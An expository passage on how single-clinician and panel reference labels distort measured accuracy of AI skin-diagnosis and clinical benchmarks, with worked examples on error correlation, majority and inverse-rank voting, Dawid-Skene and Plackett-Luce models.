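With only 40 photographs, some dermatologists will also agree with each other more than usual by chance, and the researchers will tend to select them. Their agreement on new photographs will probably be lower. Researchers can check this by measuring agreement again on photographs they did not use in the selection.

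When a study selects its raters, the resulting agreement describes the people selected, though there are good reasons to select, since some people are careless or inexperienced. Cazzaniga and colleagues first validated their phone app with a few very experienced dermatologists who were known to agree closely. They then tested the six young dermatologists because they wanted more people to read the photographs, and found a kappa of 0.29.

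## What happens to a score when one clinician supplies the reference

When dermatologists disagree about a case, an AI system's score depends partly on which of them supplied the reference. A study that uses a single clinician's diagnosis as the reference in effect draws one answer from the distribution of answers dermatologists would give and treats it as correct. Most SCIN labels come from a single clinician, as do many of the diagnoses that researchers take from clinic records.

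### The highest score a system can expect

Suppose researchers pick one of the ten dermatologists at random to label the scaly plaque. Six of the ten would call it psoriasis, so a system that answers "psoriasis" has a 60% chance of matching the label. A system that answers "eczema" has a 30% chance, and one that answers "tinea" has a 10% chance, even if a skin scraping would confirm tinea.

No answer has more than a 60% chance of matching on this case. For a whole test set, the highest expected score is the average of these limits:

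highest expected score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

Here N is the number of cases, and each m is the largest share in that case's answer distribution. If dermatologists were unanimous on a third of the cases, divided as they were on the plaque on another third, and split evenly between two diagnoses on the rest, the limit would be (1 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3, or 70%. A system could exceed that limit by luck on a small test set, or by learning the habits of the particular dermatologist who wrote the labels.

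Counting more of a system's suggestions raises the limit. For the plaque, the first two suggestions could match 90% of dermatologists, and the first three could match all of them.

Researchers can't calculate the limit exactly without knowing the answer distributions, but they can estimate it from how often pairs of dermatologists agree. If the plaque's shares hold for dermatologists in general, two chosen at random would agree on it with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46. The largest share always lies between this probability and its square root, which here is 0.68. On the cases that Rikhye and colleagues collected from clinics around San Francisco, pairs of dermatologists agreed about 53% of the time. If those dermatologists were typical, the best possible system would, on average, match one of them on between 53% and 73% of first diagnoses. A human dermatologist marked against the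 same colleague would face the same limit.

### When the clinician can be wrong

The limit above concerns agreement only. To see how a measured score relates to the truth, suppose every case has one correct answer out of K possible answers. The system is right in a share a of cases and the clinician in a share r. They match when both are right, or when both are wrong in the same way. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, then:

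measured score = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)/(K − 1)

If a system is right 95% of the time and a clinician is right 85% of the time on yes-or-no questions (K = 2), both are right in 80.75% of cases and both are wrong in 0.75%. They agree in all of these cases, so the system's measured score is 81.5%. This is 13.5 percentage points below its true accuracy, mostly because the system is marked wrong when it correctly disagrees with the clinician. With 26 possible conditions, they would almost never make the same mistake by chance, and the score would drop slightly to 80.8%.

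The system's mistakes and the clinician's are seldom independent. A blurred photograph can mislead both, and someone who misses tinea is more likely to call it psoriasis than to pick another condition at random. The table shows how the overlap between their mistakes changes the score on a yes-or-no question when the clinician is right 85% of the time.

| System's true accuracy | Overlap with the clinician's mistakes | Both right | Both wrong | Measured score |
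|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 95% | As expected by chance | 80.75% | 0.75% | 81.5% |
| 95% | All the system's mistakes are shared | 85% | 5% | 90% |
| 85% | As expected by chance | 72.25% | 2.25% | 74.5% |
| 85% | All mistakes are shared | 85% | 15% | 100% |

If the clinician supplying the reference is right in 85% of cases, a system that is right in 95% can't score above 90%, because it disagrees with the clinician in at least a tenth of cases. A system that is right in only 85% scores 100% if it makes all the same mistakes as the clinician. If the 95% system's mistakes are independent of the clinician's, the 85% system overtakes it once it shares about 38% of the clinician's errors, compared with the 15% expected by chance.

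A useless system can also score well. If a clinician is right 70% of the time, a system that is right only half the time can score up to 80% against that clinician if it makes the same mistakes. Foody (2023) simulated a similar case in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*. A classifier no better than a coin toss got a fairly high Matthews correlation coefficient, a popular summary measure, because the reference was wrong in 30% of cases and its errors were correlated with the classifier's.

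Shared errors are likely wherever the same cases are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a proposal for auditing mistakes that doctors and language models have in common, cites breast screening, where the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference test detects half of typhoid patients and the new test detects 80%. If the two tests err independently, the new test's measured sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If they tend to detect the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the measured sensitivity rises to 96%, because the patients the reference detects are also easier for the new test to detect.

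### A small error rate and a rare disease

Even an accurate clinician can make a good system look poor when the disease is rare. Suppose 40,000 people send photographs of a growth, and 5% of them have skin cancer. The system has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. The clinician who labels the photographs has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and makes mistakes independently of the system.

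| | Clinician says cancer | Clinician says no cancer |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 1,800 | 200 |
| of whom the system flags | 1,710 | 190 |
| People without cancer | 1,900 | 36,100 |
| of whom the system flags | 95 | 1,805 |
| Everyone | 3,700 | 36,300 |
| of whom the system flags | 1,805 | 1,995 |

More than half of the 3,700 people labelled as having cancer are healthy. The system correctly classifies most of these healthy people as cancer-free, but the study counts each of those correct results as a missed cancer. The system's measured sensitivity is therefore 1,805 out of 3,700, or about 49%, although it detects 95% of true cancers. Its measured specificity hardly changes, at 94.5%.

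Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the general formula, which is equivalent to results that other statisticians had published earlier. If P is the prevalence, S and C are the system's sensitivity and specificity, and S′ and C′ are the clinician's, then:

measured sensitivity = [P × S′ × S + (1 − P)(1 − C′)(1 − C)] / [P × S′ + (1 − P)(1 − C′)]

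The clinician's false alarms cause the error in the measured sensitivity. If the clinician's specificity were 99% instead of 95%, the measured sensitivity would be 79%, and if it were 100%, the measured sensitivity would be correct, even though the clinician would still miss a tenth of the cancers. The measured sensitivity also depends on prevalence. With the original system and clinician but equal numbers of people with and without cancer, it would be 90%. Foody points out that sensitivity stays the same across prevalences only when the reference is perfect, though researchers often assume it always does.

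Shared errors can instead raise the system's measured sensitivity. If the system wrongly flagged the same 1,900 people as the clinician, it would be 98%. The same system could therefore appear to detect half of all cancers or nearly all of them, depending on whom it wrongly flagged.

### Why more cases do not help

A larger study estimates the measured score more precisely, but that score may differ from the system's true accuracy. With 25 cases, the usual 95% confidence interval around a score of 81.5% runs from about 66% to 97%, which includes the system's true accuracy of 95%. With 10,000 cases, the interval runs from about 81% to 82%, which excludes it.

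Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, tried to measure this extra uncertainty. The study compared HoVer-Net, a 2019 system for finding cell nuclei, with five pathologists on 1,144 possible nuclei in breast tissue. The pathologists had examined the tissue twice, once unaided and once with suggestions from a different algorithm. HoVer-Net agreed with them 54.7% of the time in both conditions.

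The average stayed stable because changes in each direction almost cancelled out. In 19.6% of the paired readings, the pathologist agreed with HoVer-Net in one condition but not the other. Olayinka's estimates of agreement with a future unaided pathologist ranged from 42% to 65%, depending on the assumptions about how the pathologists' and HoVer-Net's answers were related, how readers differed and what the missing readings would have been.

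Using one reader per case is still defensible for comparing systems. If the clinician's mistakes are independent of the systems' mistakes, a single-clinician reference usually ranks two systems correctly. In our yes-or-no example, systems with true accuracies of 95% and 85% score 81.5% and 74.5%. The better system stays ahead, but the gap shrinks from ten points to seven, so researchers need more cases to detect it. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for the same number of ratings, rating every document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. Reading 1,000 cases once each may be sensible for a research group that can afford 1,000 readings and only wants to know which of two similar models is better.

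Stable results can still be wrong. If one system shares more of the clinician's mistakes, it would have the same advantage in a repeat study with the same clinician. The best number of raters per item also depends on how the raters are organised. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimated that this number rose from 9 to 20 for a dataset on toxic language once its analysis allowed for separate groups of raters, each working on its own batch. SCIN's single readings were divided among ten dermatologists, so differences between them could also affect how many readings each case needs.

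### What one answer per case cannot reveal

Two hypothetical test sets each contain 1,000 rashes. In the first, dermatologists would unanimously diagnose 500 as psoriasis and the other 500 as eczema. In the second, every rash would divide dermatologists evenly between the two diagnoses. If only one dermatologist read each rash, both sets would have about 500 labels of each kind, and researchers could not tell the sets apart from the labels. A perfect system would score 100% on the first set but could expect only 50% on the second. If a system scored 50%, researchers would not know whether the system or the labels were responsible.

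A second reader would reveal the difference, since two dermatologists would agree on every case in one set and on half the cases in the other. It takes more than two readers to tell whether dermatologists are divided on a particular case. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), many people rated conversations as safe or unsafe, and they were close to evenly divided on about a quarter of them. According to the paper, the three to five raters researchers commonly use could easily miss such a split.

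Using one clinician as the reference also leaves more unknowns than the data can determine. On a yes-or-no question, comparing a system with one clinician sorts the cases into four groups, which give three independent proportions. From these, researchers would need to estimate at least five numbers: the prevalence, and the sensitivity and specificity of both the system and the clinician. Accounting for overlap between their mistakes adds two more. Even three test results per patient may not be enough. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes a colorectal cancer model that uses one test twice and a reference test once. To make it solvable, the reviewers had to assume, among other things, that the reference test gave no false positives and that its errors were independent of the other test's.

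If researchers know how accurate the clinician is, they can try to correct the score. In one of Sherwin's invented examples, a test has a measured sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 80%. The corrected values are 91% and 86% if the reference has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, but 85% and 100% if the reference has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%. The correction therefore depends heavily on the reference's accuracy, which researchers usually don't know.

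The correction also assumes that the test and the reference make mistakes independently. Sherwin considers this reasonable when the two work by different mechanisms, as a blood test and a scan might. A dermatologist and an AI system looking at the same photograph do not fit that description well. If we applied the correction to the system that copied all of the clinician's mistakes, its score of 100% would become a "true" accuracy of 121%. In simulations for *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every correction method tested performed poorly when the mistakes were dependent.

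Agreement between clinicians gives some indication of their accuracy. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) suggests using it to roughly gauge how misleading it would be to treat a score against one rater as a score against the truth. If two clinicians each answered 85% of yes-or-no questions correctly and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on 74.5% of cases. But two who were each right only 70% of the time would agree just as often if they shared a little over half of their mistakes.

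A more cautious approach, partial identification, is to report every true accuracy that fits the data. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) develops it for medical tests, where researchers commonly assume that the reference is perfect. In our example, suppose we know that the clinician is right 85% of the time and the measured score is 81.5%, but we don't know how the mistakes overlap. The system's true accuracy could then be anything from 66.5% to 96.5%. The comparison can't narrow that range further, and it is too wide to be much use for choosing a product.

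### A model that learned from the reference

An AI system is especially likely to share the reference's mistakes if it was trained on labels from the same source. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, studied this by asking 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with advice from an AI classifier. The classifier had been trained on labels from a public X-ray collection, and the test images came from the same collection.

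If that collection labelled some diseased knees as healthy, the classifier would probably learn to do the same. Students would gain a mark for following its wrong advice on such a knee and lose one for spotting the disease. The study would exaggerate the benefit of AI advice and hide the students' excessive trust in it.

Baltay and colleagues scored the students against the collection's labels and then against the consensus of a radiologist and two radiology trainees. With the original labels, AI advice significantly raised accuracy, from 60.4% to 65.3%. The panel considered 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with advice, which was no longer a statistically significant difference. The difference was also not significant when the researchers counted all the indeterminate images as healthy or all as diseased.

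The panel moved five knees from healthy to diseased and none the other way. The collection may have missed some disease, or the panel may have been stricter. Panel members agreed poorly before they discussed the images, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38 for healthy versus diseased, and Baltay and colleagues call the panel's labels a competing reference, not a proven improvement. Their result shows that a conclusion about AI can depend on the choice of reference, but it doesn't establish which reference was right. The loss of significance may also be partly due to the smaller number of images.

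### Wrong labels that hid correct answers

Mistakes in the reference have the opposite effect when a newer system does not share them. MedCalc-Bench tests whether language models can calculate a medical score from a patient's notes, such as one that estimates the risk of readmission to hospital. To produce the reference answers, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note and computer scripts did the arithmetic. No clinician supplied these answers, but the test isolates the effect of a faulty reference unusually well because many of the mistakes are easy to prove.

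One question, for example, required the patient's albumin, a protein in the blood. The note did not give it, and GPT-4 seems to have used the haemoglobin value of 17.1, which is impossible for albumin. The resulting label was −2.75, but the correct response was that the note lacked the data needed to calculate the score.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, recalculated the answers. They ran five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, on each of the 1,047 test questions without showing it the original label, and generally kept an answer if at least four copies agreed. This produced 887 new labels. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 were for questions found to have no computable answer. Together, these are 27% of the test.

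Physicians then answered 50 of the disputed questions, one physician per question. Their answers matched the new label on 37 questions and the original on ten. In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models, which scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones.

The original labels left these models almost no room to score higher. The old and new labels matched to within 5% on 601 of the 887 questions, so a model that gave the new answer every time would have scored about 68% on the original test. Four scores in the sixties could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that the models got a third of such calculations wrong. Anthropic published MedCalc-Bench results with its healthcare product in January 2026, and Ye and colleagues' attempt to reproduce them suggests that the company used the original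 labels.

The new labels could also be wrong, because all five copies of Gemini could misread a scoring rule in the same way, and a vote would not correct the error. If the four newer models misread it too, some of their apparent improvement would come from matching Gemini's mistake. The physicians' answers are the best protection against this, but they cover only 50 questions, and each comes from a single clinician. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that physicians can make calculation errors or disagree, and that several independent answers per question would have been better.

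Some of the questions had no single right answer. Many notes cover weeks of a patient's care without indicating whether the score should describe the patient on arrival, at the worst point or on discharge. In another case, the calculated strength of a methadone dose depended on which guideline the physician followed. An older US rule multiplies high doses by 12 to compare them with morphine, while the current one multiplies them by 4.7, and some states still seem to use the older rule. Two careful physicians could therefore give different answers without either making a mistake, as two dermatologists could with an ambiguous photograph.

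Faulty labels can also affect the models trained on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, in the same way, except that they rewarded one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. On the 50 questions that physicians had answered, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9%.

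### The Yale consultation study

The largest recent test of language models against hospital dermatologists' diagnoses also used one recorded diagnosis per case. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 5,811 cases in which doctors at Yale's hospitals had asked the dermatology service for advice about an inpatient. They gave five models the photographs, with or without the referring doctor's request, and asked for the three most likely diagnoses. The strongest model, GPT-4.1, was released in 2025 and has since been replaced by newer ones. It listed the recorded diagnosis among its three in 24.65% of cases from the photographs alone and 38.93% with the request.

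The reference was the presumed diagnosis, or list of possible diagnoses, that the consulting dermatologist recorded at the end of the consultation. This dermatologist had much better evidence than a photograph. But "presumed" suggests that some diagnoses were provisional, and a later biopsy could have changed them. Jiang and colleagues do not describe rechecking them.

Another language model, GPT-4o, decided whether each answer matched the reference, and dermatologists reviewed a sample of its decisions. They saw the recorded diagnosis and judged whether the tested model's list contained it. On hospital cases, GPT-4o recognised 81% of the answers the dermatologists accepted as correct, so the published scores may be somewhat too low. Three experts also agreed closely about which answers matched the reference, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84, but this figure doesn't measure whether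 they agreed about the diagnoses themselves.

Some of the recorded diagnoses were easier to match than others. In the published example, the request describes an "itchy bumpy rash" on the arms and legs, and the reference is "prurigo nodularis/pruritus". Prurigo nodularis is a disease that causes itchy lumps, while pruritus is the medical word for itching. An answer had to match only one of the reference diagnoses, so a model could have succeeded by restating the symptom in the request.

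Jiang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on three public collections. Its top-3 accuracy was 42.25% on DermNet, 32.35% on Fitzpatrick17k and 48.60% on SCIN. They conclude that public tests substantially overestimate how well these models would do in a hospital. They attribute the gap to harder cases in the hospital, a wider range of possible diagnoses, and photographs with poor lighting, inconsistent framing and distracting backgrounds.

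About 44% of the hospital cases were severe, compared with about 19% in the public collections. From photographs alone, GPT-4.1 scored 19.5% on the severe hospital cases and 28.6% on the rest. If only 19% of the hospital cases had been severe, those rates would give an overall score of about 27%, only two points higher than the actual one. Severity therefore explains little of the gap, though the hospital cases could have been harder in other ways. Poor photographs are a plausible cause, but Jiang and colleagues note that dermatology staff took some of the pictures, so the quality may have been better than in a typical referral.

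They also argue that the models fail mainly because they miss the right visual details, not because they reason badly. As evidence, they use dermatologists' ratings of how far each response from the four models other than GPT-4.1 concentrated on features relevant to the reference diagnosis. Correct responses scored much higher than incorrect ones, but this would be expected, because a model that diagnoses eczema will naturally describe the features of eczema. If the reference was wrong, a response that described the rash well could still have received a low rating.

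The change of reference could also explain some of the gap. GPT-4.1 scored highest on SCIN, where the dermatologists who wrote the labels had only the photographs and a short questionnaire, and lowest on the hospital cases, where the dermatologist had access to the patient. Some hospital diagnoses may have depended on information that was not in the photographs. Jiang and colleagues did not ask other dermatologists to diagnose the cases from the same photographs and requests, so we can't tell how many of the missed diagnoses they could have made.

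Errors in the hospital reference probably can't explain most of GPT-4.1's misses. If a fifth of the recorded diagnoses were wrong and GPT-4.1 matched none of those, its true top-3 accuracy with the request would be about 49%, not 39%, assuming it did equally well on every kind of case. Even if it had been right every time the dermatologist was wrong, its accuracy would be 59%.

The improvement from adding the request is harder to interpret. The request raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.1% to 46.6% when the referring doctor had suggested a diagnosis, but only from 23.5% to 32.2% otherwise. The suggestions may often have been right and helped the model reach the correct diagnosis. But the consulting dermatologist would normally have read the same request. If a mistaken suggestion led both the dermatologist and the model to the same wrong diagnosis, the study would count the model's answer as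 correct. A second dermatologist who examined the patient without seeing the suggestion could have helped distinguish between these explanations.

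## Combining several dermatologists into one reference

Suppose researchers show the scaly plaque to three dermatologists and use the majority answer as the reference. If the shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 hold for dermatologists in general, at least two of the three will diagnose psoriasis with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.648. A majority will diagnose eczema with probability 0.216 and tinea with probability 0.028. All three will give different diagnoses with probability 0.108.

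### Majority votes and discussion

If the researchers settle three-way splits at random, the reference will be psoriasis 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single reader. The chance of a majority for psoriasis grows with the size of the panel, to about 83% with 21 dermatologists and about 98% with 101, but four in ten dermatologists would still disagree with that diagnosis.

Panels with an even number of readers can also tie, as the six dermatopathologists in the study by Petzold and colleagues did on five of 73 slides. Researchers can break a tie at random, defer to the most experienced reader or drop the case, though dropping it makes the test easier.

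A panel can also settle disagreements by discussing them, which is called adjudication. Recording each member's answer beforehand lets readers see how much the discussion changed the answers. Discussion can correct a careless mistake, but Stutz and colleagues point out that it generally cannot resolve uncertainty caused by missing information. A panel therefore needs the option of calling a case indeterminate, as the panel in the knee X-ray study did for 23 of its 50 images.

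### Inverse-rank voting

A majority vote ignores everything below the first line of each dermatologist's list. Inverse-rank voting, the method behind SCIN's published weights, uses the whole list:

votes for a diagnosis = the sum, over all dermatologists, of 1 / (its rank on that dermatologist's list)

Liu and colleagues used this rule for Google's skin disease system. The table applies it to three invented lists for the plaque.

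| Dermatologist's list | Tinea | Eczema | Psoriasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tinea, then eczema and psoriasis tied | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B: psoriasis, then eczema | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| C: eczema, then tinea | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Total votes | 1.50 | 1.92 | 1.42 |
| Share of all votes | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

A majority vote would fail here, because each dermatologist has a different first choice. Under inverse-rank voting, eczema wins because it is on all three lists. Dermatologist A's tied diagnoses take up second and third place, so each gets the average of 1/2 and 1/3, or 0.42. Stutz and colleagues instead split the 1/2 for second place, so each gets 0.25. Eczema would still win, but in a closer case the handling of ties could change the reference.

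The weights are arbitrary, since nothing shows that a second choice should count as exactly half a vote. They also favour dermatologists who list only one condition. In a real case from Stutz and colleagues, one dermatologist tied two kinds of ulcer, another tied an ulcer with a disease of the small blood vessels, and the third listed only cellulitis, a bacterial infection. No diagnosis appeared on more than one list. Cellulitis gets the most votes under either way of handling ties, but only because the third dermatologist did not divide a vote.

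### Google's 2020 study

Liu and colleagues published their study as a preprint in 2019 and in a journal in 2020. Its panel method has outlasted its AI system. For example, Rikhye and colleagues began in much the same way, collecting lists and confidence ratings for the Stanford cases.

For each test case, Liu and colleagues drew three dermatologists from a pool of 14. Each dermatologist independently gave up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. The researchers used the ratings only to rank each person's diagnoses. They then mapped the diagnoses to 421 standard conditions and added up the votes, weighting each by the inverse of its rank. They left out 224 cases in which most of the panel saw more than one skin condition and 165 that most of the panel could not diagnose. The remaining 3,756 cases were therefore probably easier than the service's full workload.

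To join the pool, dermatologists had to diagnose 147 test cases with a top-3 accuracy above 60%, measured against the combined opinion of three experienced dermatologists. Liu and colleagues set this threshold low enough to leave room for disagreement on complex cases. Such a test can catch people who misunderstand the software or give vague diagnoses, but it also favours those who think like the three experts.

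To test how reproducible the reference was, Liu and colleagues gave 620 of the cases to a second panel of three dermatologists from the same pool. They compared the two panels' answers using both the full list of conditions and the 27 categories the system could choose from (26 conditions and "other").

| | Two individual dermatologists | Two panels of three |
|---|---|---|
| Same first diagnosis, 421 conditions | 0.58 | 0.71 |
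| Same first diagnosis, 27 categories | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Average overlap of lists, 421 conditions | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Average overlap of lists, 27 categories | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Panels agreed with each other more than individuals did, but choosing three different dermatologists would still have changed the panel's first diagnosis in 29% of cases, or 27% with the broader categories. By the reasoning we applied to single clinicians, even the best possible system could be expected to match such a panel's first diagnosis in only 73% to 85% of these cases. Rare conditions were overrepresented in these cases, so the limit may be higher for an ordinary caseload.

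Agreement within the panels also varied greatly by disease. In the full test set, all three dermatologists agreed on the first diagnosis in 62% of acne cases (267 of 428) and 32% of eczema cases (229 of 719), but in only 15% of melanoma cases (four of 27) and 4% of allergic contact dermatitis cases (two of 49). Liu and colleagues had no pathology results, so a score for detecting melanoma on this set is measured against some of the panels' least certain answers.

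Eighteen other clinicians then diagnosed 963 of the cases, with two dermatologists, two primary care physicians and two nurse practitioners reading each one. The researchers scored everyone both against the panel's combined first diagnosis and against the first diagnosis of any panel member.

| First diagnosis | Matches the combined diagnosis | Matches at least one member |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2019 system | 0.67 | 0.80 |
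| Dermatologists | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Primary care physicians | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Nurse practitioners | 0.41 | 0.54 |

Before the test, Liu and colleagues recorded their main question as whether the system was at most five percentage points worse than the dermatologists. The system met that standard comfortably.

The system's score on all 3,756 cases rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when a match with any panel member counted as correct. This rule takes minority opinions into account, but it is most lenient where the panel is most divided, because more answers count as correct. For the plaque, "psoriasis" would match at least one of three dermatologists 94% of the time, and "tinea" 27% of the time.

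The system may have had an advantage over the human readers. Liu and colleagues trained it on 14,021 earlier cases from the same service to predict each diagnosis's share of the inverse-rank votes, so it learned how a group of dermatologists would vote, whereas each human reader gave an individual opinion. Also, when human readers tied diagnoses for first place, the researchers picked one at random, which affected 13% of the dermatologists' first diagnoses. The system's four-point lead could partly reflect these differences rather than better diagnostic ability.

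### Estimating how reliable each reader is

Inverse-rank voting gives a careless dermatologist as much influence as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each reader's error rates and the correct answers together, without a separate answer key. If the error rates were known, the calculation for one case would be simple:

probability that diagnosis k is correct ∝ (how common k is) × (reader 1's chance of giving their answer if k is correct) × (reader 2's chance of giving theirs) × …

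Suppose a patient has either psoriasis or tinea, and the two are equally common. Two dermatologists who are each right 70% of the time say psoriasis, and one who is right 95% of the time says tinea. Multiplying the probabilities of their answers gives 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0245 if the patient has psoriasis and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.0855 if the patient has tinea. The probability of tinea is therefore 0.0855 / 0.11, or 78%, even though the majority chose psoriasis.

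In practice, nobody knows the error rates at the start. The method begins with provisional answers, such as the majority votes, and checks how often each reader disagreed with them. It uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each diagnosis in each case, updates the error rates from the new probabilities, and repeats until the estimates barely change. For each reader, it estimates a table of how often they give each answer for each true diagnosis, so it can detect a habit such as diagnosing tinea as psoriasis.

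Estimating such tables takes a lot of data. With 27 categories, each reader's table contains 702 unknown numbers, and Google's 14 panel members averaged about 805 readings each. A study of that size would have to merge categories or assume that readers resemble each other.

Medical statisticians use a closely related approach, latent class analysis, to evaluate diagnostic tests when no test is perfect. "Latent" means that the patient's true condition is never observed directly. With three readers and a yes-or-no question, there are eight possible patterns of answers, which give seven independent proportions. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Three readers can therefore supply just enough data to estimate the unknowns, while one clinician and one AI system can't. But the calculation assumes that, for a given true condition, the readers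 make their mistakes independently, and with three readers no data are left over to test that assumption. Four readers would give 15 proportions for nine unknowns, which would allow some testing of it.

Both methods can fail when dermatologists make the same mistake. If most of them mistake a certain form of tinea for psoriasis, the calculation will count their agreement as evidence that they are right. It will also assign a low reliability to the dermatologist who recognises the tinea and give that person's answers less weight in future. Testing skin scrapings from even some of the patients would help reveal the mistake.

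### A model of ranked lists

The Plackett-Luce model replaces the arbitrary weights of inverse-rank voting with an explicit description of how a dermatologist lists diagnoses. In the model, each condition has a plausibility, and the plausibilities add up to one. The dermatologist draws the first diagnosis using these plausibilities as probabilities, removes it, then draws the next from the remaining conditions.

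If the plausibilities are 0.6 for psoriasis, 0.3 for eczema and 0.1 for tinea, the list "psoriasis, eczema, tinea" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.45, and the list "tinea, eczema, psoriasis" has a probability of 0.1 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or 0.03. If a dermatologist ranks two conditions equally, researchers add the probabilities of every order the tie allows.

Researchers reverse this reasoning by starting with the lists and looking for the plausibilities that would make them most probable. With only three lists, many sets of plausibilities may fit almost equally well. A single best estimate hides this uncertainty, as a majority vote does.

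### Scoring against many plausible references

Stutz and colleagues, whose 2023 preprint led to a revised version in 2025, proposed keeping the whole range of plausible references. Their method has four steps:

1. Use the dermatologists' lists to generate many sets of plausibilities for each case.
2. Take the most plausible diagnosis in each set as a possible reference.
3. Score the AI system against every one of these references.
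4. Average the results.

For N cases and M sampled references per case, the result is:

adjusted top-k accuracy = (1/N) × Σ (number of the case's M references that are among the system's first k suggestions) / M

where the sum runs over all the cases. If all the samples for every case have the same top diagnosis, this is the ordinary top-k accuracy.

Stutz and colleagues generated the samples in two ways, one based on the Plackett-Luce model and the other on random variation around the inverse-rank shares. Both methods require a setting for how much to trust the dermatologists. High trust keeps the samples close together, as if more dermatologists had given the same lists, and low trust spreads them out. Since nobody knows the right setting, the researchers repeated the analysis with several.

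For the growth that could be a haemangioma or a melanoma, Stutz and colleagues' inverse-rank formula converts the six dermatologists' lists into 2.83 votes for haemangioma and 2.33 for melanoma, so a conventional test set would record haemangioma. They compared two classifiers on this case. Model A suggested haemangioma and two kinds of mole, while Model B suggested haemangioma, a mole and melanoma. Both would be correct on top-3 accuracy against the single label. Against the sampled references, Model B scored 100% under Plackett-Luce and 99% under the inverse-rank version, while Model A scored 70% and 52%. Model A's adjusted scores are lower because it left out melanoma, which five of the six dermatologists had listed.

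They then tested four classifiers on 1,939 cases from Google's collection, with 1,000 samples per case. In at least a quarter of the cases, the top diagnosis varied substantially between samples. A classifier's top-3 accuracy differed by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable sets of references. Developers often choose between models on smaller differences. However, two systems' scores may rise and fall together, so researchers should compare them on the same samples before dismissing a lead.

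Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty but left many cases in doubt. Even a system's accuracy on "high-risk cases" is hard to define, because the dermatologists' lists often support more than one level of risk. The ranking of the four classifiers also changed when the researchers required a classifier's top two or three suggestions to match the top two or three reference diagnoses exactly.

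Placing more trust in the dermatologists did little to settle the top diagnosis in at least 250 cases. Two dermatologists who informally reviewed some of the most uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to inconclusive pictures or missing information, and only a little to mistakes. But the adjusted score depends on the chosen model and trust setting, and neither necessarily reflects how dermatologists behave.

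### Why a single label made the scores too high

Random errors in a reference usually make a good system score lower than it would against the truth, as in the examples with a single clinician. Stutz and colleagues found that reducing each set of lists to one label made their classifiers look better, but they used a different comparison, the score the classifiers would get if researchers allowed for other references that the same lists support.

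Suppose the leading diagnosis ranks first in 80% of the sampled references and the alternative ranks first in the other 20%. If a system includes the leading diagnosis among its suggestions 90% of the time and the alternative 50% of the time, it scores 90% against the single label. Its adjusted score is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%.

The single label gives a higher score whenever a system finds the leading diagnosis more often than the alternatives. That is likely for classifiers such as these, which were trained on inverse-rank votes and so learned to favour the diagnosis dermatologists usually put first. A single label would give too low a score to a system that was unusually good at finding the alternatives.

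A score that is "too high" in this sense may still match the system's true accuracy. If the leading diagnosis were always correct, the ordinary score would be accurate and the adjusted score would be too low. Only evidence from outside the panel, such as a biopsy, could show which score is closer to the true accuracy.

Averaging over references also cannot make a very ambiguous case informative. If dermatologists divide evenly between two diagnoses, an expert and someone choosing between the two by coin toss will each match a randomly chosen dermatologist half the time. Elangovan and colleagues argue that experts almost always need high certainty in the reference answers to score well, and that when certainty is low, they may score no better than people labelling at random.

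### Lists that come with a guarantee

A single label can also hide an AI system's overconfidence. If a system gives psoriasis a probability of 100% on every case like the plaque, its confidence will look perfect against the majority label, although four in ten dermatologists would disagree. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that adjusting a model's confidence to fit majority labels tends to understate the readers' uncertainty, and that the problem grows as readers disagree more.

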